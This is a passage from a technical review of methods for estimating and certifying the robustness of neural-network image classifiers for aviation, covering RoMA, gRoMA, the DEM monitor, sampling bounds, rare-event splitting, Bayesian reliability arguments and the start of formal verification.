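| Cat | 2.888% | 8.77% |
| Bird | 2.774% | 8.87% |
| Ship | 1.611% | 6.63% |
| Airplane | 0.857% | 5.18% |
| Truck | 0.610% | 4.26% |

The network was almost five times as likely to make a confident error on a noisy image of a cat as on a noisy image of a truck. Levy and Katz suggest that a certification authority could set a separate requirement for each category, for example a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs. Safety assessors would also need to know which wrong label the network chose, as the ADIMA example showed, but RoMA records only the highest score given to any wrong label, not which label received it.

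Levy and Katz describe the standard deviations for cats and trucks as very small. With roughly 900 images per category, they are small enough to show that the averages really differ, but the standard deviation for cats is three times the average. Since a probability can't be negative, most cat images must be fairly safe while a minority are very fragile. Tit and colleagues note that such non-robust inputs dominate the failure rate over a whole data set. If one image in 100 has a 50% chance of a confident error, the average chance is at least 0.5%, however robust the other 99 are.

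RoMA also produced no estimate for 9.52% of the images, and the averages leave them out. If those images had an average error probability of 10%, the overall average would rise from about 1.6% to 2.4%. The share without an estimate grew to 18% when Levy and Katz tried a range of perturbation sizes. They suspect that very small noise makes all the scores nearly equal and very large noise spreads them almost evenly, and that Box–Cox can't turn either distribution into a normal one.

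Such a figure determines how common the noise can be. Suppose a network labels one image per landing and a confident error is a major failure condition, limited to 10⁻⁵ per landing. Noise of this size could then affect at most one landing in 610 if the network were as robust as VGG16 is on trucks, or one in about 2,900 if it were only as robust as VGG16 is on cats.

### gRoMA: scores for whole categories

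RoMA's basic result concerns one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category by running RoMA on a sample of images, averaging the results and calculating how far the average might be from the true value. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz define their target as the probability that random noise added to an image from the sample changes a given label's score by less than a set amount. Their algorithm computes something slightly different because it uses RoMA, which checks whether a wrong label's score passes a threshold.

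Levy and colleagues tested 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category on a DenseNet, another type of image classifier. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane images all showed the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data, so they expected a high score. The tool skips any image that the network misclassifies without noise, so the scores do not reflect the network's 6.3% error rate on ordinary test images.

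For the margin of error, Levy and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to stray from the true average:

P(average is off by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²)

R is the width of the range in which every value must lie. With t set to 0.05, or five percentage points, the reported chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for ships and lower for every other category.

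These figures depend on the choice of R. A plr score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so R should be 1. With 100 images, the formula then gives a bound of 2e^(−0.5) = 1.21, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Levy and colleagues instead set R to ten standard deviations of the observed scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed. In RoMA's earlier results, most images scored close to 100% and a few scored far lower, which suggests the distribution isn't normal. A sample of 100 could easily miss the low-scoring images.

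Even if the margin of five percentage points were right, it is much larger than the 0.39-point gap between the best and worst categories. With that margin, a score of 99.91% is compatible with an error probability of 5%, which is 5,000 times as large as 10⁻⁵.

Levy and colleagues call gRoMA the only scalable tool that accurately measures robustness for whole categories. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) had already proposed a measure that averages local robustness over a data set, though not one for each category.

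### DEM: checking each answer in operation

RoMA and gRoMA assess a network before it enters service. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) is a runtime monitor that applies the same idea to each answer as the network gives it. When an image arrives, DEM makes 1,000 noisy copies, runs the network on them and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count is above a threshold, DEM accepts the answer. Otherwise, it flags the answer for a person to examine.

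The reasoning is that a correct answer usually survives a little noise, whereas an adversarial input often sits in a small pocket of wrong answers, so noise tends to knock it out. Engineers have to choose the amount of noise and the threshold in advance, separately for each category. They collect images that the network labels correctly and use an attack called PGD to turn them into adversarial inputs, changing each pixel by at most 0.005. Then they try 150 noise levels with every possible threshold, and keep the pair with the best value of

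0.3 × (share of correct answers accepted) + 0.7 × (share of adversarial inputs flagged).

The weights reflect the view that accepting a wrong answer is worse than flagging a correct one. The table gives results for a ResNet, a third type of image classifier, and compares them with those of LID, an earlier detector that examines the activity of the network's neurons.

| Category | Correct answers accepted by DEM | Adversarial inputs flagged by DEM | Adversarial inputs flagged by LID |
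|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% | 54% |
| Truck | 86% | 95% | 45% |
| Horse | 65% | 88% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% | 52% |

DEM caught far more adversarial inputs than LID in every category, but LID accepted more of the correct answers in most categories. In a second version, Katz and colleagues set two thresholds so that DEM can accept an answer, reject it or mark it as unknown. A person then needs to check only the unknown answers.

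Katz and colleagues state in their introduction that success rates in some categories are "sufficiently high to meet the aerospace regulatory requirements", but later write that the results as a whole do not meet certification standards. Both statements can be true, so the claim must be judged on the best category. For frogs, DEM missed about 1% of 452 adversarial inputs. With a 1% miss rate, keeping accepted errors to 10⁻⁵ per answer requires that no more than one in 1,000 answers reaching the monitor be wrong. For 10⁻⁹, the limit is one in ten million.

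Katz and colleagues did not measure how often wrong answers would reach the monitor. The ResNet mislabelled 11.65% of ordinary test images, but they removed those images before testing DEM. The results therefore don't support the claim, even for the frog category. Individual categories wouldn't be useful on their own either, because a landing system can't choose which categories it sees.

DEM would also raise many false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag about 10 correct answers among frogs for every wrong one it caught, and more than 500 among cats. A pilot would not have time to check half of the network's answers during an approach.

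A more basic problem is that DEM's tests used crafted inputs, whereas a scratched lens causes errors by chance. All 1,000 noisy copies of the image still contain the scratch. If the scratch makes a taxiway look like a runway, the copies may well agree on "runway", and DEM would accept the answer.

### Bounds that assume no curve

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, dispense with the bell curve. They define the margin as the score of the right label minus the score of a chosen wrong one, so a negative margin means an error. They then draw N noisy inputs and find the smallest margin. If it is zero or more, none of the samples was an error of this type, and the error probability is at most p* provided that

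N ≥ (2/p*) × (ln(1/α) + 1)

where α is the chance that an unlucky sample makes this conclusion false. With p* = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, the engineer needs 25,026 samples without an error. The formula holds for any network and any distribution of noise. Its cost is proportional to 1/p*, so a target of 10⁻⁹ would take about 25 billion samples.

On networks that recognise handwritten digits, Anderson and Sojoudi could certify noise roughly 7 to 44 times as large as an earlier method, PROVEN, could at the same error probability. The comparison slightly favours sampling, because PROVEN derives its bound by analysing the network, so the bound has no α and does not depend on which samples are drawn.

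A second method suits networks that output a quantity, such as height, rather than a label. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, look for a region that contains the output with high probability, and check that the whole region is safe. For the height network, a safe region might be all heights within 50 feet of the true one. The sample formula is the same except that the number of adjustable values that describe the region replaces the 1. Their example used an ellipse with three adjustable values, which requires 291 samples at p* = 0.1 and α = 10⁻⁵. The network was small and had randomly chosen weights, so the example does little more than illustrate the calculation.

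*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also treats the network as a black box. Its measure suggests an upper limit, with high probability, on the mean squared error from a given amount of input noise. For an altimeter, this is less useful than a bound on the chance of a 50-foot error, because the mean can be low even if the network occasionally makes a very large mistake.

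### Rare-event splitting

Webb and colleagues reach much smaller probabilities by breaking one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. They adapted a technique called multi-level splitting, which dates from 1951. For each noisy image they calculate s, the highest wrong score minus the score of the right label, so that s ≥ 0 means an error. They set levels L₁ < L₂ < … that rise towards zero, and use the identity

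P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ the last level before zero).

The method starts with 10,000 noisy images and keeps the tenth that are closest to an error. The lowest s among these becomes the first level. The method copies the survivors until there are 10,000 images again, then moves each copy at random in many small steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the level. It repeats this process with the new set until the level reaches zero. Nine rounds, each keeping one image in ten, correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁹. The probabilities are multiplied as at an AND gate in a fault tree, but each one is conditional on the earlier rounds, so the events need not be independent.

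Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined which of 500 properties of this network could be violated, and 172 could. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion samples for each property, and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million weights.

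Webb and colleagues considered importance sampling but chose splitting instead, because importance sampling works poorly with large numbers of input values. Levy and Katz mistakenly dismiss their method as importance sampling. They object that a few heavily weighted samples can ruin the estimate. The main weakness of splitting is in its random steps. If the copies don't move far enough, they stay similar to their parents and may never reach some of the regions that contain errors.

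Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, reduced the computation that splitting needs and added a guarantee. Their version keeps as few as two noisy images and repeatedly replaces only the one further from an error. If no error has turned up after a set number of replacements, it certifies that the error probability is below a chosen threshold p*. With a 1% chance of certifying wrongly, this takes 64 replacements for p* = 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for p* = 10⁻³⁰. Each replacement takes a few dozen runs of the network, so the total number of runs is in the thousands.

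The 1% holds exactly only if every replacement is independent of the image it came from, which would take an unlimited number of random steps. Tit and colleagues used 20 to 40, so the 1% may not hold in practice. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions, and compared the results with those of an exact verifier on 225 cases. The verifier found violations in 112 cases, and the sampling method wrongly certified nine of them.

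Tit and colleagues explain that their p* of 10⁻⁵⁰ was still not low enough, which would mean that the violations are too rare ever to occur by chance. They may be right, but it is also possible that the random steps never reached the violations. Ten repetitions gave identical decisions, but all ten could have missed the same region.

They also tested large photographs from ImageNet. With ε = 0.02 and p* = 10⁻¹⁵, they could certify 81% of the images that a ResNet50 labelled correctly, using about 1,500 runs of the network per image. At ε = 0.06, the share fell to 59%. So the method can certify many individual images at the low error probabilities aviation requires, but a large minority fail certification, and those images would dominate a fleet's error rate.

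Later work has mostly tried to improve how the samples are moved. Tit and colleagues move them using the network's gradient, which shows how to change an image to bring it closer to an error. On a simple model with a known error probability of 10⁻¹², this was much more accurate than moving them without it for the same amount of computation. They warn that rare-event methods tend to underestimate the error probability, with most runs somewhat low and an occasional one far too high. This is a problem for a safety assessment because an underestimate makes the network look safer than it is. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) gives a related warning from structural engineering, where too few samples at each level can make the result badly inaccurate.

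In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) estimate errors by attacking the network to find a weak region and then sampling around it. The attack's quality limits the estimate's accuracy, and the method can't handle images as large as ImageNet's.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the definition of failure probability that Webb and colleagues introduced, now as something to reduce during training. Researchers have also begun to standardise their comparisons, with a benchmark called *PRBench* (2025).

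### Uniform noise and real disturbances

Almost all of this evidence comes from data and disturbances unlike those an aircraft would meet.

| Method | Test data | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| RoMA | Small photographs | Uniform noise |
| gRoMA | Small photographs, including A320s | Random noise of limited size |
| DEM | Small photographs | Crafted attacks |
| Anderson and Sojoudi's label method | Handwritten digits | Uniform noise |
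| Webb and colleagues' splitting | Car trajectories, digits, small photographs | Uniform over the allowed range |
| Tit and colleagues' splitting (2021) | ACAS Xu, digits, large photographs | Ranges of encounters for ACAS Xu; uniform noise for images |

ACAS Xu is the only aviation system among them. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and each test covered a range of possible encounters rather than the errors of a particular sensor. The A320 pictures in gRoMA's test show an airliner from outside, so they don't resemble a runway camera's images.

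*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 estimators from the wider literature. Twelve of them also use noise that keeps each input within a fixed distance of the original, two use changes such as rotation, and one changes characters in text.

Uniform noise is a reasonable first model of a grainy image sensor but a poor model of a scratch, although Levy and Katz give scratches as an example of what RoMA addresses. A scratch may change only a line of pixels, but by half the brightness range, whereas noise with ε = 0.04 changes every pixel slightly and independently. Independent changes largely cancel out when the network sums thousands of values. A scratch changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so its effects are more likely to accumulate.

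The methods don't require uniform noise. RoMA, Anderson and Sojoudi's method, and Webb and colleagues' method all accept any distribution of perturbations. An engineer could photograph runways through a few hundred worn lenses, model the damage and sample from that model. But the resulting probability would be only as accurate as the model, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who assess networks rarely know the true distribution.

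Their answer is to define a set of plausible distributions and report the robustness under the worst of them:

robustness(x₀) = the lowest value, over all distributions in the set, of P(x gets the right label)

The result lies between the two definitions at the start of this section. If the set contains a single distribution, it is ordinary probabilistic robustness, without the exemption for hesitant errors. If the set contains every distribution within ε, it is worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the worst image. Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution by training a flexible noise generator against the network. On standard image collections, they measured lower robustness with this noise than with the usual uniform or bell-shaped noise.

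The search covers only the distributions that the generator can produce, and it may miss the worst of those, so the true minimum could be lower than the one found. An applicant would also have to persuade a regulator that the set includes every kind of lens damage the fleet will meet. This is easier than naming one exact distribution but still requires data on worn lenses.

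## How much sampling can establish

RoMA can estimate an error probability of 10⁻⁹ from only 1,000 samples because it extrapolates from a fitted curve. Without the curve, an engineer would have to run far more trials and count the failures. The number of trials needed shows how much of RoMA's result comes from the curve.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose an engineer runs n independent trials, drawn at random from the conditions of actual use, and sees no failures. If the true failure probability were p*, the chance of such a clean run would be

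(1 − p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np*)

To claim that the true probability is below p*, with a chance of at most α of being misled by a lucky run, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p*

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. The last column assumes that each trial is one flight hour.

| Target p* | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence | Time for the example fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 3 hours |
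| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 307 years |

A single failure raises the 4.6 in the rule to 6.6, so a 10⁻⁹ claim would take 6.6 billion trials. Anderson and Sojoudi's formula requires more than twice as many failure-free samples as this rule because it also covers problems with several adjustable values.

Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses for its margin of error, is much more demanding. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators fix an acceptable failure probability and that developers use RoMA and gRoMA to show they have met it. They write that the inequality lets a developer work out in advance how many samples 10⁻⁹ needs at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. For values between 0 and 1 and a margin t on one side, it is

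n = ln(1/α) / (2t²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

That is 500 million times as many samples as the zero-failure rule requires. Hoeffding's inequality needs more because it must hold even for events that happen half the time, whose averages fluctuate much more than those of rare events. Levy and Perl concede that it is conservative and might reject a safe network. With a billion samples and no errors, it would support a claim of only 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the zero-failure rule would support 5 × 10⁻⁹.

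In the CIFAR-10 experiment, RoMA ran ten million noisy images in 37 minutes, or about 4,500 a second. At that speed, 4.6 billion images would take 12 days and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take 16 million years. At 12 days, direct counting is slow but feasible for a single photograph, although Levy and Katz call it infeasible.

Testing 4.6 billion noisy copies of 10,000 photographs still covers only 10,000 independent scenes. If the network handled all of them well, the zero-failure rule would show only that fewer than about 1 scene in 2,200 is fragile. Computers can easily generate more noise, but new scenes have to come from flying or from a simulator that engineers have reason to trust.

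### From flight hours to images

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If errors are independent and any wrong image counts as a failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour becomes

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image

Changing the unit doesn't reduce the testing. The zero-failure rule now asks for 1.7 × 10¹⁴ images, which is 4.6 billion hours of video.

Errors in successive images tend to cluster, as the earlier height example showed, so a filter that requires three successive images to agree, like the one in that example, helps less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the network could be wrong on 3 × 10⁻⁵ of images and still meet 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is about a billion times the error rate allowed without the filter.

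Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clustering with two numbers: x, the overall failure probability, and λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is 0.99, failures come in runs that average 100, or ten seconds of video. The chance of n successes in a row is then

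(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When x is small, an engineer needs about 1/(1 − λ) times as many clean images to support the same claim about x. If λ is 0.99, that is about 100 times as many.

Clustering also means fewer separate failures for the same number of wrong images. If the safety assessment counts each run as one failure, the network can be wrong on 2.8 × 10⁻¹² of images, a hundred times the earlier figure. The two effects cancel, and the test still takes 4.6 billion hours. But the filter becomes nearly useless, because at λ = 0.99 about 98% of runs last at least three images and get through it.

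### Extrapolating into the tail

RoMA avoids these numbers by fitting a bell curve to the network's highest score for any wrong label on each noisy input, then extrapolating from the curve. Suppose that across 1,000 noisy copies of an image, these scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.6 is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the curve gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ that a score exceeds it.

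Now suppose that one rare combination of pixel changes, with a probability of 10⁻⁴, makes the wrong score jump to 0.9. The chance that 1,000 copies contain no example is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

In those cases, the 1,000 scores given to the Anderson–Darling test really do come from a bell curve, so they will usually pass. RoMA then reports a figure more than a hundred billion times too low. By the zero-failure rule, the engineer would need 46,000 copies to have a 99% chance of catching even one example. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can certify an unsafe system if sampling misses a narrow region of failures.

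How well the bell curve fits matters much more than ordinary sampling error. If the curve were exactly right and the true probability were 10⁻⁹, 1,000 samples would usually give an estimate between about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. An assessor might tolerate that range for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### RoMA against exact counts

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that splits the input range into smaller and smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. It then adds up the unsafe regions to get the true error probability. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks.

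| Network | True error probability | RoMA's estimate | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

RoMA's estimates were never off by more than one percentage point. Levy and Perl take this as confirmation that statistical methods can be accurate enough for safety-critical fields, but one percentage point is 1,000 times the target for a major failure condition and ten million times the target for a catastrophic one. A program that always reported no errors would also be within one percentage point on any network that fails less than 1% of the time.

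These networks fail so often that the comparison hardly tests the extrapolation. Counting errors in 10,000 random inputs would typically give a rate within half a percentage point of the true one, without fitting a curve. RoMA's estimate was too low on four of the six networks, but six cases are too few to show a consistent bias.

Exact Count also ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu networks in the comparison. RoMA gave the networks robustness scores between 97.21% and 99.18% in under 16 minutes each, and there are no exact figures to check these scores against.

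An experiment with typing errors had the same limitation. Levy and colleagues used 500 sentences to estimate how often a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative would keep the right label after one wrong character. Their estimate was 94.44%, and when they tried every possible typo in all 1,821 sentences, they got 94.61%. The estimate was close even though the scores had failed the normality test, probably because the model made errors on more than 5% of inputs, which is often enough to measure without a good fit in the tail.

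### Why random noise rarely finds the worst direction

Random noise has to be far stronger than a crafted perturbation to cause an error, and a simplified case shows why. An image has 3,072 values, and a flat boundary separates the right label from a wrong one. The boundary is 0.1 away from the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. Each value receives independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

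The total length of the noise is typically 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.1, eleven times the distance to the boundary. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of just 0.02. Crossing the boundary takes a value five standard deviations above the mean:

P(error) = P(Z > 0.1 / 0.02) = P(Z > 5) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

An attacker can put the whole change in the most effective direction. If all the values matter equally, moving each by 0.1/√3,072 ≈ 0.0018 in the right direction is enough, which is less than half a step on the 0–255 brightness scale. This is why random and crafted perturbations differ in size by a factor of √d, or about 55.

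The network resists noise mostly because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. If uniform brightening moved the image directly towards the boundary, an exposure change of 0.0018 would cause the error every time. The error probability also depends very strongly on the amount of noise. If an ageing sensor's noise rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the boundary is only 3.3 standard deviations away and the error probability rises to 4 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,500 times as high. An engineer who measured noise on a new camera could therefore underestimate the error probability across the fleet, even if the sampling was done correctly.

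Real boundaries are curved, and an image may have several nearby, so the example can't be used to estimate an actual network's error rate. It does show why a random test that finds no errors is weak evidence that a network can withstand crafted inputs. A test on a million noisy copies of this image would have a 75% chance of finding no errors.

### The ultra-reliability debate

Software engineers argued about such failure probabilities long before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued against trying to measure them. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it first failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would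 take an average of 114 years.

"Reliability growth" models predict a program's failure rate from how quickly testers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, removing a program's first six bugs reduced its failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

Testing faster than real time helps only if a system makes decisions rarely. At one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program makes ten or more decisions a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real time.

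Redundancy does not remove the need for long testing, because somebody has to show that the redundant versions fail independently. Ruling out rare joint failures takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the rate that independence would give. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

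Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an assessor's prior beliefs and update them with evidence. If the assessor has no useful prior knowledge and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

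So the system has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After a million failure-free hours, it would have a 6% chance of getting through the example fleet's next year without a failure.

An assessor could start with stronger beliefs, but a good development process isn't enough to justify them. Even if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an assessor who knew nothing about it beforehand can give the eleventh only an 11/12 chance of success. Adding test results to process evidence improves the case, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination is still far from enough to establish the required reliability.

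The argument is about what assessors can know before a system enters service, not how safe the system is. Years of use later showed that telephone exchanges with complex software had achieved very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's software standard for requiring very low failure probabilities but accepting evidence that could not demonstrate them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted with some frustration that others had since used their argument to defend that standard. They also denied having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the budget.

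If a simulated landing takes one minute, 10,000 computers could run 4.6 billion of them in about ten and a half months, enough for a claim of 10⁻⁹ per landing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such testing has become feasible, but point out that doubts then shift to the simulator and to the program that checks each answer. More simulated landings won't reduce, say, a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as lens wear.

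Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that standards which ignore this may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level.

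### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, but rarely enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this situation, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and is least favorable to the desired claim.

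Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 99% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁹. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁹. After n failure-free trials, the confidence is

0.9e^(−n × 10⁻¹⁰) / (0.9e^(−n × 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.1e^(−n × 10⁻⁹))

which reaches 99% at about 2.7 billion trials. Starting out 90% sure of something ten times better than the target saves less than half the testing.

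The method can establish far more if there is some chance that the software is perfect, the idea Rushby uses to explain the assurance levels. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes an experiment to test the same reasoning, in which failure-free flight tests could supply some of the confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and it then handles k demands correctly. By a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the program has at least a 97% chance of handling the next k correctly too, and at least a 93% chance of handling the next 10k. This chance never drops below 90%, however long the program runs. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who starts with no knowledge, gets 50% for the next k.

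An image network gets little of this benefit because its developers know it is imperfect. Salako and Muhammad also caution that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another.

Testing can be counterproductive when the trials may not be independent. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing ten million independent trials. But if a network fails 10% of the time and the tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail, the chance of a clean record is 90%, no matter how many tests there are. A longer clean run is therefore stronger evidence for the second explanation over the first.

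Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that for this reason an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become even less confident after a long run of successes. In some cases, the assessor ends up more confident after a few failures than after none, because isolated failures show that the tests were not all alike.

Operators can also use conservative inference to decide how quickly to put a system into service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving vehicles, in which operators deploy a few vehicles first and add more as the record of safe operation grows. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take about 18 months to log the 460,000 failure-free hours required for a target of 10⁻⁵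 failures per hour. The network could run in the background during those flights, with no control over the aircraft. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the same fleet would need about 15,000 years.

The same work describes ways to carry evidence over from an old version of the software to a new one, if the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. This is hard to argue for a retrained network, which may do better on average but worse in some conditions, such as snow.

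### Realistic conditions and smaller targets

All these calculations assume that the trials follow the operational profile, the mix of conditions met in actual use. Rare conditions need not be rare in testing, however. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers re-enact an uncommon driving situation 1,000 times on a test track, varying it at random, and estimate the failure probability as

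(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no failures, this gives about 10⁻³. If the situation came up once in 100,000 hours, it would contribute about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The engineers could not have established that figure by driving and waiting for the situation to occur.

Levy and Perl suggest dividing the whole error budget into separate allowances for glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. A disturbance that occurs once in 100,000 hours could cause an error one time in 10,000 and contribute only 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, and 46,000 trials without an error would support that one-in-10,000 rate. The reduction in trials depends on listing every disturbance and knowing how often it occurs, and existing service records don't include the rate for lens damage.

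Designers can also set a less demanding reliability target for each component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that never allowed claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection as well. EASA's exclusion of networks from levels A and B has a similar effect. Two channels with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ would together meet 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that assumption of independence.

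### Using near misses

Neural networks have one advantage over the programs in the 1993 debate. When an ordinary program works, testers can't tell how close it came to failing, and Littlewood and Strigini emphasized that such programs fail because of unlucky combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A typical image network's scores change continuously with its input, so testers can see an error approaching when the gap between the top two scores shrinks.

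Engineers can speed up testing by measuring errors at a higher noise level and extrapolating back to the original one. In the flat-boundary example, doubling the noise to 0.04 raises the error probability to 0.6%, which a few thousand samples can measure. That result implies that the boundary is 2.5 standard deviations away. At the original noise of 0.02, the boundary is 5 standard deviations away, so the estimated error probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The extrapolation would be wrong if the boundary were curved or a second one lay nearby.

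Rare-event splitting extrapolates less because it keeps sampling around near misses until it reaches actual errors. Its random steps may still never reach some regions that contain errors.

Splitting also reduces only the number of noisy copies needed for each image. An engineer who applied it flawlessly to 10,000 photographs would know how the modelled noise affects each one, but could say only that fewer than about 1 scene in 2,200 is fragile. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 460,000 independent scenes, each correctly labelled.

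## Proofs that cover every disturbed input

Testing a network on noisy copies of an image can miss a rare combination of pixel changes that causes an error, no matter how many copies an engineer runs. Formal verification avoids this problem by reasoning about all the disturbed inputs at once. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program called a verifier, or solver, then tries either to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output or to find one that does, but it often runs out of time first.

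### Bounding a two-neuron network

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use this network to introduce their solver in *Reluplex*. They say the network's output always equals its input, but the equations give |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative.

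Suppose x is a sensor error between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the limits for y are 0 and 2. That range includes forbidden values, so the method can't prove that y stays within 1.5, even though y never exceeds 1. The limits are loose because the method doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x, which prevents them from both being large.

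Splitting the problem into two cases makes the limits exact:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which also lies between 0 and 1.

These cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. In a larger network, simple limits can stay loose even after splitting. But once the solver has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming gives the exact range.

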